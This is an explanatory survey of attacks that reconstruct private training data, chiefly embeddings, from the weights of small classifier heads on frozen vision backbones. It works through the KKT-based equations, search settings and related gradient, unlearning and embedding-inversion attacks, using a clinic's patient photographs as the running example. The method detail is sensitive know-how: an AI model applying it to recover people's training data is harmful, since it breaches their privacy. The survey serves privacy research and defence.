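# Reconstructing Training Data in Embedding Space

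## What is reconstructed, from what, and in which space

Training-data reconstruction means recovering particular examples from a model's training set without access to that set. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, and for years attackers searched directly for the pixels of the training images. Many classifiers now in use are instead trained on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a large pretrained network computes from the images. An attack on such a classifier first recovers the embeddings and may then recover the images.

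Suppose a clinic wants to classify photographs of skin lesions as harmless or suspicious, but has only a hundred labelled photographs, far too few to train a large vision network from scratch. It downloads a public network already trained on a very large collection of pictures, runs each photograph through it once, and trains a small classifier on the outputs. The clinic then releases the small classifier, perhaps inside a medical device, but keeps the photographs on its server.

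The large network, which the clinic keeps fixed, is called the backbone and written F. The list of numbers that F computes for a photograph is the photograph's embedding, or feature vector. The small classifier is called the head and written φ. A head with a single linear layer is called a linear probe. Reusing a pretrained network on a new task is called transfer learning. Training only a new head is a common way to do this because it takes little compute and works with small datasets.

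Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*, attacked this arrangement using photographs of food, animals and plants instead of medical ones. They write an input image as s, its embedding as x = F(s), and the head as φ, so the complete classifier is φ(F(s)). Each image had 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers. Each of the four backbones (ViT, DINO, DINOv2 and CLIP, all public transformer networks) turned that into an embedding of 768 numbers. The head had one hidden layer of 500 units. Each two-class head was trained on only 100 images, yet seven of the eight correctly classified more than 95% of unseen test images, so someone might plausibly deploy classifiers like these. Before training, the team subtracted the average embedding and divided by the standard deviation, and they count those two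 statistics as part of φ. Strictly, then, x is a standardised embedding.

Oz and colleagues describe their result as the first reconstruction of "feature vectors of intermediate layers". These vectors are the embeddings x₁ to xₙ, which F outputs and φ takes as input. They are an ordinary training set for the head φ, and also the outputs of an intermediate layer in the complete classifier φ(F(s)). Both descriptions fit because F is frozen, so each photograph has the same embedding throughout training. When all the layers of a network train together, the intermediate values change at every step, and there is no fixed set of vectors for the final weights to encode. Oz and colleagues left that case to future work, and their result gives no reason to think that an attacker can recover feature vectors from arbitrary hidden layers of arbitrary networks.

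Reconstructing a photograph from the head takes two steps. The attacker first recovers candidates x̂ for the training embeddings, then looks for an image ŝ whose embedding F(ŝ) matches x̂. The second step, embedding inversion, does not use the head and can fail even when the first succeeds. If it fails, the attacker still has roughly the vector that the clinic's software would compute from the patient's photograph, and can compare it with the embedding of any photograph they have.

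### What the attacker holds

Releasing a trained head is only one way information can leak. An attacker who has the head's weights and the public backbone can try to reconstruct the clinic's training set. Under certain conditions, training drives the weights towards a weighted sum of terms, one for each training example closest to the decision boundary, and the attacker solves for examples that would produce that sum.

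Several clinics might instead train a model together without pooling their photographs. In federated learning, each participant computes the gradient (the direction in which the weights should change) on its own data and sends only that to a central server. A server that follows the protocol can still try to reconstruct the data from the gradients it receives. In *Cocktail Party Attack*, Kariyappa, Guo and colleagues (2022) did this for convolutional image networks by separating the combined gradient of one fully connected layer into the individual embeddings that had entered it, then inverting each embedding into an image. The target is again training data, but only the batch of examples that produced that gradient. This work came two years before that of Oz and colleagues, so their claim to be first holds only for attacks that start from finished weights.

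A patient may also ask the clinic to delete her data. The clinic retrains the head without her photograph, and anyone who kept the old head now has two versions that differ by one person. In *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024) showed that for simple models this difference can reveal the deleted training example. Their attacker knows both sets of weights, the embedding function and some public data from the same distribution, but has never had the training set. The attack recovers the deleted person's embedding and then searches for an input that matches it. In the image experiments that used an embedding, it was a fixed mathematical transformation into 4,096 random Fourier features rather than a pretrained backbone. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains only 3,072 numbers, fewer than its embedding, so inversion was probably a good deal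 easier than it would be from a 768-number summary of a large photograph.

Finally, an attacker may get hold of an embedding directly. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) considers text embeddings exposed in databases, memory caches, traffic between services and stolen storage. Its attacker can query the embedding model and collect pairs of texts and embeddings to practise on, but has no access to the original text or the model's internals. *DRAG* (Lei, Chen and Chen, 2025) studies images under split inference, where a user's device runs the first layers of a network and sends the result to a server that runs the rest. The server then tries to recover the image. *DRAG* assumes that the server has full knowledge of the layers on the device, which is reasonable when those layers come from a frozen public model.

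In both of these studies, the target is an input that need not have been used for training, and the attack does not show whether it was. The attacker already has the embedding and skips the first step. A successful inversion therefore shows how much an embedding reveals about its image or text, but not how much a head's weights reveal about the embeddings it was trained on.

In *SoK*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) compare ten reconstruction attacks on common measures and classify them a little differently. They call an attack static if the target dataset stays fixed during training, as with a released head, and dynamic if the target is the data behind a particular change, as with gradients or paired versions. Their scheme doesn't cover stored embeddings, because no training is involved. They also distinguish white-box access, where the attacker has the model's internals, from black-box access,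 where the attacker can only send queries. They mention a case that mixes the two, in which a released head sits on top of a backbone that answers only through an online interface.

Wen and colleagues define a successful reconstruction attack as one that recovers the entire training dataset. They score attacks on how closely the recovered examples match the originals and what share of the dataset they cover. None of the ten attacks achieved exact reconstruction, but recovering even one photograph can violate a patient's privacy if it is hers. Wen and colleagues also distinguish reconstruction, in which the attacker has to search for unknown records, from membership inference, in which the attacker already has a record and only has to decide whether it was in the training set.

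### Embedding space, generator latent space and class representatives

Researchers in this area use "latent", "feature" and "embedding" loosely, so attacks with similar descriptions can differ a great deal. Identifying the quantity the attacker adjusts during the search helps distinguish them. In an embedding-space attack on a head, the attacker adjusts the 768 coordinates of the vector x̂ directly and doesn't use an image until the search is over.

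An image generator's latent space is a different thing. A generator G is a network that turns a code z into a realistic picture. Jia and co-authors, in *The Secret Revealer*, introduced attacks that use a generator of this kind to invert deep networks, and Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at GAN Priors*, set the old and new objectives side by side. Let L be the classification loss and y the class of interest. In the notation above, the older attacks minimise

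L(φ(F(s)), y) over the pixels of s,

while the generator attacks minimise

L(φ(F(G(z))), y) over the code z,

usually with an extra term that keeps the picture realistic. The code has far fewer numbers than the image, so the search is smaller. But every code stands for a picture, and the picture is what the attacker is after.

This approach requires a suitable generator, and Kariyappa and colleagues point out that the data to train one may not be available in fields such as medicine and finance. The generator also affects the reconstruction, and a sharp image may owe its sharpness to the generator. In *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared attacks on shared gradients and found that searching a generator's codes gives images of high visual quality that match the originals only in meaning.

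Qiu and colleagues also adjust what they call intermediate features, the values that pass between blocks of the attacker's generator. Oz and colleagues instead recover intermediate vectors of the classifier under attack, each of which comes from a real training image.

Some attacks involve both spaces. Lei and colleagues adjust the latent code of Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, until the picture it produces has an embedding close to the intercepted one. They measure distance in embedding space, but they reconstruct an image.

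Class-representative model inversion has a different aim from training-data reconstruction. The attacker searches, in any of these spaces, for an input that the classifier assigns to a chosen class with high confidence. The result is typical of the class but need not resemble any individual training example. Oz and colleagues tested two versions of this attack as baselines, one adjusting the vector at the head's input and the other adjusting the image at the backbone's input. Both produced pictures loosely related to the classes, and both did worse than their own method. Searching in embedding space was evidently not enough to match that method, which requires the candidates to jointly account for the trained weights. The baseline only requires each candidate to fit a label.

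Whether model inversion counts as reconstruction is disputed. Wen and colleagues include it, but note the objection that it yields only one representative per class. Their measurements partly support the objection. They used the attack from *The Secret Revealer* to generate as many faces as the training set contained, then measured the share of training faces that were the closest match to at least one generated face. This share fell from 100% with 1,000 training images to between 32% and 38% with 20,000, depending on the similarity measure. It fell for the other attacks as well, and Wen and colleagues suspect that current attacks mostly capture general information about a dataset and few details of individual samples.

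The term "data reconstruction" can also refer to recovering data from outside the training set. *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment* (Yang, Chang and Liang, 2019) distinguishes it from "training class inference" and uses it to mean recovering an input from the prediction scores that a classifier gave it. The input need not come from the training set, so the attack is closer to inverting a stored embedding than to recovering a training set.

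### Pixel-space attacks from 2015 to 2022

Attacks on embeddings grew out of earlier work that searched for images. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, attacked face-recognition models they had trained on ten pictures each of 40 people. Their attacker knew a person's name and could read the model's confidence scores. Starting from a blank image, the attack changed the pixels step by step to raise the confidence for that name. Against the simplest model, this took 1.4 seconds on average, and crowd workers asked to pick the person out of a line-up or say the person was absent were right about 75% of the time.

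The line-up photographs came from the validation set, so the models had never trained on them. The test was whether people could recognise the person, which didn't require reproducing any particular training photograph. Because each class was a person, even a typical image of the class breached privacy, whereas a typical image of the clinical class "suspicious lesion" doesn't identify anyone.

In one of the 2015 variants, Fredrikson and colleagues attacked a model built from autoencoders (networks that compress an input and then restore it). They searched among the compressed codes of the model's first layer, and at every step they decoded the candidate into pixels, removed noise, sharpened it and encoded it again. The goal was to reconstruct an image of a face, so this was not an embedding-space attack, although it is easy to mistake for one.

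Four years later Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, recovered individual training images. Their attacker starts with a random image and a random label, computes the gradient this pair produces, and adjusts both until the gradient matches the one a participant shared. On small pictures of digits, objects and faces, the results were almost identical to the originals. The networks had random, untrained weights, and the team had replaced some components to make the networks smooth enough for this optimization.

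Zhu and colleagues already searched among embeddings to reconstruct text. Words cannot change gradually, so the researchers adjusted vectors in the language model BERT and then looked up the nearest entry in BERT's table of word vectors. That lookup is simple because the table is finite, but a backbone such as DINO has no such table for photographs.

Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, were, as far as they knew, the first to recover particular training images from a finished classifier alone, which neither attack above had done. They trained small fully connected networks on 500 images to tell either animals from vehicles or odd digits from even ones, and recovered dozens of recognisable training images from the weights. As an example of the danger, they described a medical device containing a model trained on patient records.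 Their demonstration was very different from that example. The images were tiny, training ran for a million passes over the data, and the animal-vehicle classifier was right on only 77.6% of test images.

*Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023) extended the method to more than two classes, more standard training and models trained on 5,000 images, and left text, time series and tabular data as open problems. Other researchers doubted the method's reliability. According to *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025), one study found that the outcome depends heavily on the random starting point and that the search can end in plausible images that were never in the training set. Oz and colleagues used the equations of Haim and colleagues with embeddings in place of images.

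## Recovering training vectors from a classifier's weights

The attacker has all of the few hundred thousand weights in the clinic's classifier head. Oz and colleagues work back from these weights to the training embeddings by solving an equation that the trained head approximately satisfies. The equation comes from theoretical work on which solutions gradient descent tends to reach.

### An equation linking weights to training data

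θ is the vector of all the head's weights. In a two-class problem, the head computes a single number φ(x, θ) from an embedding x, and the sign of that number is the prediction. The label yᵢ is +1 if photograph i shows a suspicious lesion and −1 if it shows a harmless one. The example's margin is the product yᵢφ(xᵢ, θ), which is positive when the prediction is correct. A larger margin means the example is further from the decision boundary.

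The hidden units in these heads are ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Take a head with one hidden layer of such units and no biases (constants added to a unit's input). Multiplying all its weights by c multiplies its output by c². A network is homogeneous if scaling the weights by c always scales the output by some fixed power of c. Anyone can enlarge the margins of a homogeneous network just by scaling up the weights, which changes none of its predictions. A fairer comparison looks for the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1:

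minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢφ(xᵢ, θ) ≥ 1 for every i.

This is the maximum-margin problem. Ordinary training instead minimises a loss such as the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−q)), summed over the examples, where q is the margin. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved a connection between the two for homogeneous networks trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If the loss falls low enough that every training example must be on the correct side of the boundary, the weights then grow without limit, while their direction approaches KKT points of the maximum-margin problem. The proof left open whether the direction could keep moving among several such points. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, ruled this out for a broad class of networks that includes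 ReLU networks, by showing that θ/‖θ‖ converges to a single direction.

A KKT point (after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker) is a weight vector θ for which there are numbers λ₁ to λₙ, called multipliers, that satisfy four conditions:

1. θ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∇φ(xᵢ, θ)
2. yᵢφ(xᵢ, θ) ≥ 1 for every i
3. λᵢ ≥ 0 for every i
4. λᵢ = 0 for every example whose margin is not exactly 1

The gradient ∇φ(xᵢ, θ), taken with respect to the weights, gives how much the output for xᵢ would change if each weight rose slightly. Condition 1 makes the weight vector a weighted sum of these gradients, one per training example. Condition 4 makes every term zero except those of the margin examples, which lie closest to the boundary.

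The logistic loss helps explain why so few examples influence the final weights. An example with margin q contributes to the gradient of the loss in proportion to 1/(1 + e^q), which is close to e^(−q) when q is large. An example with a margin of 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much as one with a margin of 20. This gap widens as the weights grow, so late updates come almost entirely from the examples with the smallest margins. These updates eventually outweigh both the random starting weights and the other examples' early contributions.

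Lyu and Li point out that a KKT point need not be the best solution to the maximum-margin problem, but the attack only requires the KKT conditions to hold. The theorem determines only the direction of the weights, so the attack cannot use conditions 2 and 4, which contain the number 1, a value that is correct for only one length of the weight vector. Haim and colleagues built their attack on conditions 1 and 3, which still hold when the weights are rescaled, though the multipliers may need rescaling too.

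### One neuron at a time

For a head with one hidden layer and no biases, the equation becomes concrete. Let wⱼ be the 768 weights leading into hidden neuron j, and aⱼ the single weight leading out of it. Then

φ(x, θ) = Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ · x).

An embedding activates neuron j if wⱼ · x is positive. In that case the gradient of the output with respect to wⱼ is aⱼx, and otherwise it is zero. Putting this into condition 1 gives, for every neuron,

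wⱼ = aⱼ Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, summing only over the examples that activate neuron j,

aⱼ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ max(0, wⱼ · xᵢ).

Each neuron's incoming weights are a weighted sum of the training embeddings that activate it, with opposite signs for the two classes. A head with 500 neurons gives the attacker 500 sums over different subsets of the same embeddings. A linear probe has no hidden neurons and gives only one sum, which is consistent with Oz and colleagues' report that the attack works poorly on linear heads.

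A case small enough to check by hand has two training embeddings of two numbers each: x₁ = (4, 0) with label +1 and x₂ = (−0.6, 0.8) with label −1. The following head with two neurons satisfies all four conditions:

- Neuron 1 has w₁ = (0.5, 0) and a₁ = 0.5. Only x₁ activates it.
- Neuron 2 has w₂ = (−0.6, 0.8) and a₂ = −1. Only x₂ activates it.

The output is 0.5 × 2 = 1 for x₁ and −1 × 1 = −1 for x₂, so both examples have a margin of 1. The multipliers are λ₁ = 0.25 and λ₂ = 1. The equation gives 0.5 × 0.25 × (4, 0) = (0.5, 0) for neuron 1 and −1 × 1 × (−1) × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−0.6, 0.8) for neuron 2, which match the neurons' weight vectors.

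An attacker sees only the six weights and has to guess embeddings and multipliers that reproduce them. Suppose the guess for x₂ is right and the guess for x₁ is (1, 1) with a multiplier of 1. The guess for x₁ wrongly activates neuron 2 as well as neuron 1. The equations give w₁ = (0.5, 0.5) and w₂ = (−1.6, −0.2), and the squared error over all six weights is 2.29. If the attacker changes the guess to (1, 0), it no longer activates neuron 2 and the error drops to zero.

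The recovered vector (1, 0) points in the same direction as the true (4, 0), but it is a quarter as long, and its multiplier is four times too large. Without biases, both solutions satisfy the equations, because the embedding and its multiplier appear only as a product. A bias in the hidden layer would help, since its equation contains the multipliers without the embeddings. Oz and colleagues found that their candidates could have very different lengths from the true embeddings, and wrote that they did not fully understand why. Part of the reason may be that a change in length can be offset by a change in the multiplier. They compare vectors by cosine similarity, which ignores length.

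In this example, each neuron's weights are a rescaled copy of one embedding. If a third embedding with label +1 also activated neuron 1, w₁ would be a₁(λ₁x₁ + λ₃x₃), and the attacker could not separate the two embeddings without other neurons activated by only one of them. Real heads mix many embeddings, so reading the weights directly recovers very little. Haim and colleagues displayed the 1,000 first-layer weight vectors of their image classifiers as pictures, and at most three or four looked like training images. Solving the equations for the same classifiers recovered dozens.

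### Why weight decay helps the attacker

The theorem describes the limit of infinitely long training, which networks approach extremely slowly. Lyu and Li's rates imply that the length of the weight vector in a network with one hidden layer grows only as the square root of the logarithm of training time. This is why Haim and colleagues trained their networks for so long. They also started with unusually small random weights in the first layer, which seemed to speed up convergence. Reconstructions were noticeably worse with standard starting weights. Few people train classifiers this way, so for a while the attack seemed to have little practical relevance.

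Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction*, found that weight decay removed the need for small starting weights. Weight decay is a routine way to limit overfitting by adding a penalty on the size of the weights, so that training minimises

Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−yᵢφ(xᵢ, θ))) + (μ/2)‖θ‖²,

where μ sets the strength of the penalty. When training has converged, the gradient of this total is zero. Working out the gradient and rearranging gives

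θ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∇φ(xᵢ, θ), with λᵢ = 1 / (μ(1 + e^(yᵢφ(xᵢ, θ)))).

This is condition 1 again, but the derivation only requires training to reach a point where the gradient of the penalised loss is small, rather than infinite training time and a homogeneous network. Every example now has a positive multiplier, but the multipliers fall steeply with the margin, so the examples nearest the boundary still dominate. An example with a margin of 2 has about 48 times the multiplier of one with a margin of 6.

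Buzaglo and colleagues got far more good reconstructions with some settings of weight decay than with small starting weights, and those settings also left more training examples near the boundary. Weight decay also let them recover images from small convolutional networks, where Haim and colleagues had failed. They also reconstructed examples from classifiers that still made mistakes on their training data, a case that Lyu and Li's theorem does not cover. The same derivation works for other losses, including squared error, and the examples with the highest loss were again the easiest to recover.

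Oz and colleagues attacked only heads trained with weight decay, and they note that the method performs much worse without it. They justify the attack with the maximum-margin theorem, but the derivation from weight decay probably explains more of their success, because the theorem describes the limit of infinite training and these heads were trained for 10,000 passes.

### The search

The attacker knows θ and can compute ∇φ for any embedding. The unknowns are the embeddings and the multipliers. Oz and colleagues set up m candidate vectors x̂₁ to x̂ₘ, each with a label and a multiplier, and minimise the squared error in condition 1:

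L = ‖θ − Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∇φ(x̂ᵢ, θ)‖².

The head's weights stay fixed throughout. At each step, the search adjusts all the candidates and multipliers together to reduce L.

The attacker does not know the number n of training examples, so the number of candidates m has to be set high. Haim and colleagues recommend at least 2n, with half the candidates labelled +1 and half −1, and keep these labels fixed. This provides enough candidates of each label regardless of how the real labels are split. Surplus candidates need not spoil the fit, because several can converge on one training example and share its multiplier, or a candidate's multiplier can be zero.

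Oz and colleagues start the search by drawing each multiplier uniformly between 0 and 1, and each candidate from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The method also needs two adjustments, both from Haim and colleagues.

One is a lower bound on the multipliers. Condition 3 allows a multiplier of zero, but a candidate with a zero multiplier has no effect on L, so reducing L doesn't move it towards a training vector. The attacker therefore adds a penalty, Σᵢ max(λₘᵢₙ − λᵢ, 0), which pushes every multiplier above a small positive value λₘᵢₙ, to make as many candidates as possible behave like margin examples. The bound can distort lengths. In the two-neuron example the true multiplier of x₁ is 0.25, so with λₘᵢₙ at 0.5 the search would favour a vector at most half as long as the real one.

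The other adjustment smooths the derivative of ReLU, which jumps from 0 for negative inputs to 1 for positive ones. In that example, the error fell to zero only after the guess stopped activating neuron 2. Because the derivative is flat on both sides of the jump, it gives a gradient-based search no direction in which to move a candidate to switch a neuron on or off. The attacker therefore replaces the jump with a smooth S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−αz)), where z is the neuron's input. A large α keeps the curve close to the original jump, while a small one gives the search more guidance but makes the equation less accurate. The replacement affects only the derivative, so the head's outputs don't change.

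The right settings vary from one head to another, and the attacker has no way to calculate them. Oz and colleagues repeat the whole search with settings drawn at random from these ranges:

| Setting | Range | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.000001 to 1 | Size of each step |
| σ | 0.000001 to 1 | Spread of the starting candidates |
| λₘᵢₙ | 0.01 to 0.5 | Lower bound on the multipliers |
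| α | 10 to 500 | Sharpness of the smoothed derivative |

Each head gets 50 to 100 runs with 500 candidates per run, which produces 25,000 to 50,000 vectors. For a training set of 100 images, the great majority of these must be duplicates, poor approximations or noise, and choosing among them is a separate problem. A low value of L isn't enough to identify the training vectors. *No Prior, No Leakage* defines a "KKT set" as any set of inputs that brings the error to zero. The training set fits that definition, but other sets may fit it too.

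Haim and colleagues illustrated the search with 20 points on a circle, with labels alternating between the two classes. They trained a three-layer network on these points, then started 100 candidates at random positions in the plane. The candidates recovered all 20 points with a little noise. The team removed the remaining stray candidates by discarding those with small multipliers and merging near-duplicates. Model inversion on the same network found seven of the 20 points.

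### More than two classes

With C classes, the head produces C scores and predicts the class with the highest. The theory then assigns each training example a separate multiplier for every rival class, because the example has to beat each rival by a margin. Buzaglo and colleagues first searched for all these multipliers at once, and the attack failed. They then observed that an example is usually closest to the boundary with just one rival, so all but one of its multipliers are zero. This allowed them to replace the margin yᵢφ(x̂ᵢ, θ) with

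(score of the correct class) − (highest score of any other class)

and return to one multiplier per candidate. The rest of the method stays the same.

This version worked, and classifiers with more classes proved more vulnerable. Buzaglo and colleagues trained two networks on 500 small colour images each, one with two classes and one with ten. They counted a reconstruction as good if its structural similarity to a training image was above 0.4. Structural similarity is a standard measure of visual likeness that equals 1 for identical images. The two-class network yielded 40 good reconstructions and the ten-class network yielded 101. They attribute this to the extra boundaries between classes, which leave more training examples close to a boundary. However, the ten-class network classified only 32% of test images correctly, which is too low for practical use.

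### Experiments with four backbones

Earlier demonstrations generally suffered from poor accuracy, a problem that transfer learning largely removes. Oz and colleagues used photographs from two public collections, iNaturalist and Food-101, because the images were not necessarily in the backbones' training data. The iNaturalist task was to separate animals, such as insects, snails, birds and alligators, from plants and fungi. The Food-101 task was to separate five dishes, including bruschetta and churros, from five others, including pizza and paella. Each training set had 50 images per class.

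The team trained a two-class head for each combination of the two tasks and four backbones. After 10,000 passes of gradient descent, all eight heads classified their training images without error. Seven reached at least 95% accuracy on test images, and the eighth, DINO on the food task, reached 85%. The team also trained two heads with more classes, again on 100 images each. One distinguished ten dishes with 84% test accuracy, and the other four groups of animals with 96%.

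Oz and colleagues set weight decay to 0.08 or 0.16, values they picked from a range in which test accuracy was high. Accuracy generally rose until weight decay reached about 0.1 and began to fall at about 0.3. A clinic that tuned its head for accuracy would tend to settle in the same range, without knowing that the setting also helps an attacker.

To measure success, the team paired each training embedding with the most similar candidate. A real attacker could not do this, so the results show what the candidates contain, not what an attacker could pick out. The team then used a separate method to turn the vectors back into images. For all eight two-class heads, the best candidates produced images that clearly resembled particular training photographs in content. Lower-ranked candidates produced weaker matches, often showing just the same general kind of thing. The attack also worked on the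 two heads with more classes.

For every training image, Oz and colleagues plotted the cosine similarity between its embedding and the best candidate against the head's output for that image. The attack recovered embeddings nearest the decision boundary best and those far from it poorly, in line with the theory. Some people in a training set are therefore more at risk than others. In the clinic's case, the most exposed patients would be those whose lesions are hardest for the head to classify, and patients with textbook lesions would be safer.

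The attack did not require unusually long training. Oz and colleagues tracked one head, trained on DINO embeddings of food images, and counted the training embeddings that had a cosine similarity above 0.75 with some candidate. The count began to rise after about 1,000 training steps and levelled off at around 2,000. Test accuracy rose by more than another 1.5 percentage points by step 10,000, so stopping early enough to prevent the leak would have made the classifier slightly worse.

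Each weight in the head supplies one equation, and each training example adds 769 unknowns, which are its 768 coordinates and a multiplier. A two-class head with 768 inputs, 500 hidden units and no biases has 384,500 weights. With 100 training examples there are 76,900 unknowns, so there are five equations for every unknown. Oz and colleagues also varied the width of the hidden layer and the number of training images, and recovered more embeddings when the head had more weights per unknown. They still recovered some from a training set of 2,000 images.

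Buzaglo and colleagues had seen the same pattern with pixels. In an experiment with two-class networks of different widths, they recovered all of a ten-image training set even from fairly narrow networks, but never more than 8% of a 500-image set, even with 1,000 units in each hidden layer. Their largest attempt used 5,000 images and layers of 10,000 units. Most of the images lay on or near the margin, but only a few dozen passed the threshold for a good reconstruction. Perhaps a better search could recover more from the same weights.

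### Conditions for the attack

The attacker needs the head's architecture and all of its weights. Query access isn't enough, although Haim and colleagues suggest that an attacker could first use it to steal a copy of the model and then attack the copy. The attack also doesn't work well on every head, and some of its conditions are stricter than others.

The maximum-margin theorem requires zero training error, which every head in the experiments of Oz and colleagues reached. This is easy with 100 images and a strong backbone. Reconstruction may not strictly require it, since Buzaglo and colleagues recovered images from networks that had not fitted all their training data. Homogeneity also seems to matter less in practice than in the proof. Haim and colleagues obtained good reconstructions from a network that was not homogeneous because it had biases in every hidden layer.

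Weight decay is harder to do without. A head trained without it reaches a small gradient long before it nears a KKT point, so the equation the attacker solves may be badly wrong. Small initial weights can compensate, but someone training a head in the ordinary way has no reason to use them.

Oz and colleagues attacked only heads on frozen backbones, and a small head of this kind can train to convergence with little compute. They did not test models whose whole backbone was fine-tuned, but they point out that such fine-tuning takes more resources and is less common than training on fixed embeddings.

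### Attempts to extend the attack in 2025 and 2026

Several later works build on these equations or attack the same kind of classifier. *Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) also targets new layers trained on top of a frozen network, but with training sets of 10 to 40 images, fewer than Oz and colleagues used. In one experiment with faces, 10% of the training images belonged to the positive class, whereas the earlier attacks mostly used balanced data.

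*ImpMIA* (2025) uses the KKT conditions for membership inference. The attacker already has a pool of real examples and looks for those that best satisfy the conditions for a given network, which avoids searching over unknown coordinates. *ImpMIA* describes the reconstruction attacks in this line of work, including the one on transfer learning, as limited to a few thousand training examples and mostly to simple networks.

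Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Reconstruction*, improved the search. Ordinary gradient descent can stall in flat regions where L is still well above zero. Their method looks for candidates at which L curves downwards in some direction. It splits such a candidate into two copies, each with half the original multiplier, and shifts them slightly in opposite directions along that line. They tested it on the attack of Haim and colleagues with 500 images. In the original search, L kept falling while the candidates first moved closer to the training images and then drifted away. Splitting brought them closer again.

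Splitting produced real but modest gains. Shen and colleagues also added it to a related attack by Loo and colleagues, which requires the network's initial weights. They looked at colour images that at least one version of the attack had reconstructed reasonably well. Of the 25 with the largest gains, 21 came out better with splitting. Images that the original attack had reconstructed badly hardly changed. All these tests used training sets of 100 to 500 small images, so they don't show how much splitting would help with 768-number embeddings.

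*Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs training data from the change in the weights during training instead of their final values. The attacker therefore also needs the initial weights, which a clinic would have no reason to publish. The method assumes squared-error loss, and the experiments use synthetic data and small colour images. The theoretical guarantee covers a network with a fixed random first layer in which only the final linear layer learns. This looks like a linear probe on a frozen backbone, the case in which Oz and colleagues had trouble.

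The resemblance doesn't help an attacker much in practice. Tansley and colleagues search for the inputs to the frozen layer, and their guarantee requires that layer to be very wide. Earlier work they build on found that recovery becomes possible when the number of trained weights grows in proportion to the number of unknown input values. A two-class linear probe on one of the four backbones has 768 weights, far fewer than the roughly 15 million pixel values in a hundred photographs.

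## What changes when the unknowns are vectors instead of pixels

Haim and colleagues searched for pixels, while Oz and colleagues searched for embeddings. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, 196 times as many as the 768 in its embedding. Having fewer unknowns does not necessarily make the attack work better, because a head that takes smaller inputs also has fewer weights, and the attacker's equations come from the weights.

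### Counting equations against unknowns

Let p be the number of weights in the head and n the number of training examples. Each example contributes d + 1 unknowns, which are its d coordinates and one multiplier, so the attacker has p / (n(d+1)) equations per unknown. Oz and colleagues hypothesise that more examples become recoverable as this ratio rises. For the head with 500 hidden units and 100 training embeddings, the ratio is 384,500 / 76,900, or 5.

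Now suppose the clinic trains a head of the same width directly on the pixels. Each hidden unit needs 150,528 incoming weights instead of 768, and the head has 75,264,500 weights in all. The unknowns grow in step, to 15,052,900, and the ratio is again 5. In any head with one hidden layer of W units, one output and no biases, each unit has d incoming weights and one outgoing weight. That makes p = W(d+1), so

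p / (n(d+1)) = W(d+1) / (n(d+1)) = W/n.

The dimension d cancels out of the ratio of parameters to unknowns. Including biases barely changes the ratio, which becomes 5.007 for embeddings and 5.00003 for pixels. This arithmetic implies that moving to embeddings makes the search smaller without making the equations better determined, though it is not an experimental result. A linear probe does badly in either space because it has only d weights, which makes its ratio about 1/n, or 0.01 for 100 examples.

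The cancellation depends on the head's shape. If the head has two hidden layers, the number of weights between them doesn't depend on d, so smaller inputs improve the ratio. With two hidden layers of 1,000 units each and 500 training examples, the ratio is about 2.0 for full-size photographs, 2.7 for the 32 by 32 images that Haim and colleagues used, and 4.6 for embeddings.

Small inputs help far more when the attacker uses only the last layer's weights. In *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*, Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2025) studied networks with a random, fixed first layer. Here p counts only the last layer's weights and can be chosen independently of d, the number of values in each input. Their theory and experiments both point to a threshold for reconstruction near p = dn, where n is the number of training examples. In one experiment they used 100 small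 images of frogs and trucks, each made of 3,072 numbers, so dn was 307,200. The network fitted all the labels once p passed 100, but the reconstruction error fell only when p reached the order of dn. At ten times dn, the reconstructions looked the same as the originals.

By the same rule, the threshold for 100 embeddings would be 76,800 weights, compared with about 15 million for 100 full-size photographs. The two-class heads used by Oz and colleagues have only 500 weights in the last layer, so an attacker would also need the first layer's weights.

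The search space can also be smaller than the number of coordinates suggests. For example, 100 photographs lie in a subspace of at most 100 dimensions, even if each has 150,528 coordinates. Tansley and colleagues estimate this subspace from how the first layer's weights change during training, because without weight decay every update to those weights is a combination of training inputs. They then search only inside it. In a test on synthetic data with 60 coordinates but 30 true dimensions, this roughly halved the width needed for reconstruction from the last layer.

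If a head satisfies condition 1, an attacker may be able to find the subspace without knowing the head's initial weights, since each neuron's incoming weights are then a weighted sum of training inputs. The attacker would then have at most 100 coordinates to search per example, for both photographs and embeddings. The ratio would still be 5, because the equations for directions outside the subspace would hold automatically and no longer constrain the search.

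An attacker could also keep the head that was trained on embeddings and search for pixels directly, passing every candidate image through F. That leaves 384,500 equations for about 15 million unknowns, or 39 unknowns per equation. The head also cannot distinguish two photographs with the same embedding, so the attacker would have to rely on prior knowledge of what photographs look like. Recovering the vectors first postpones this difficulty to the second step.

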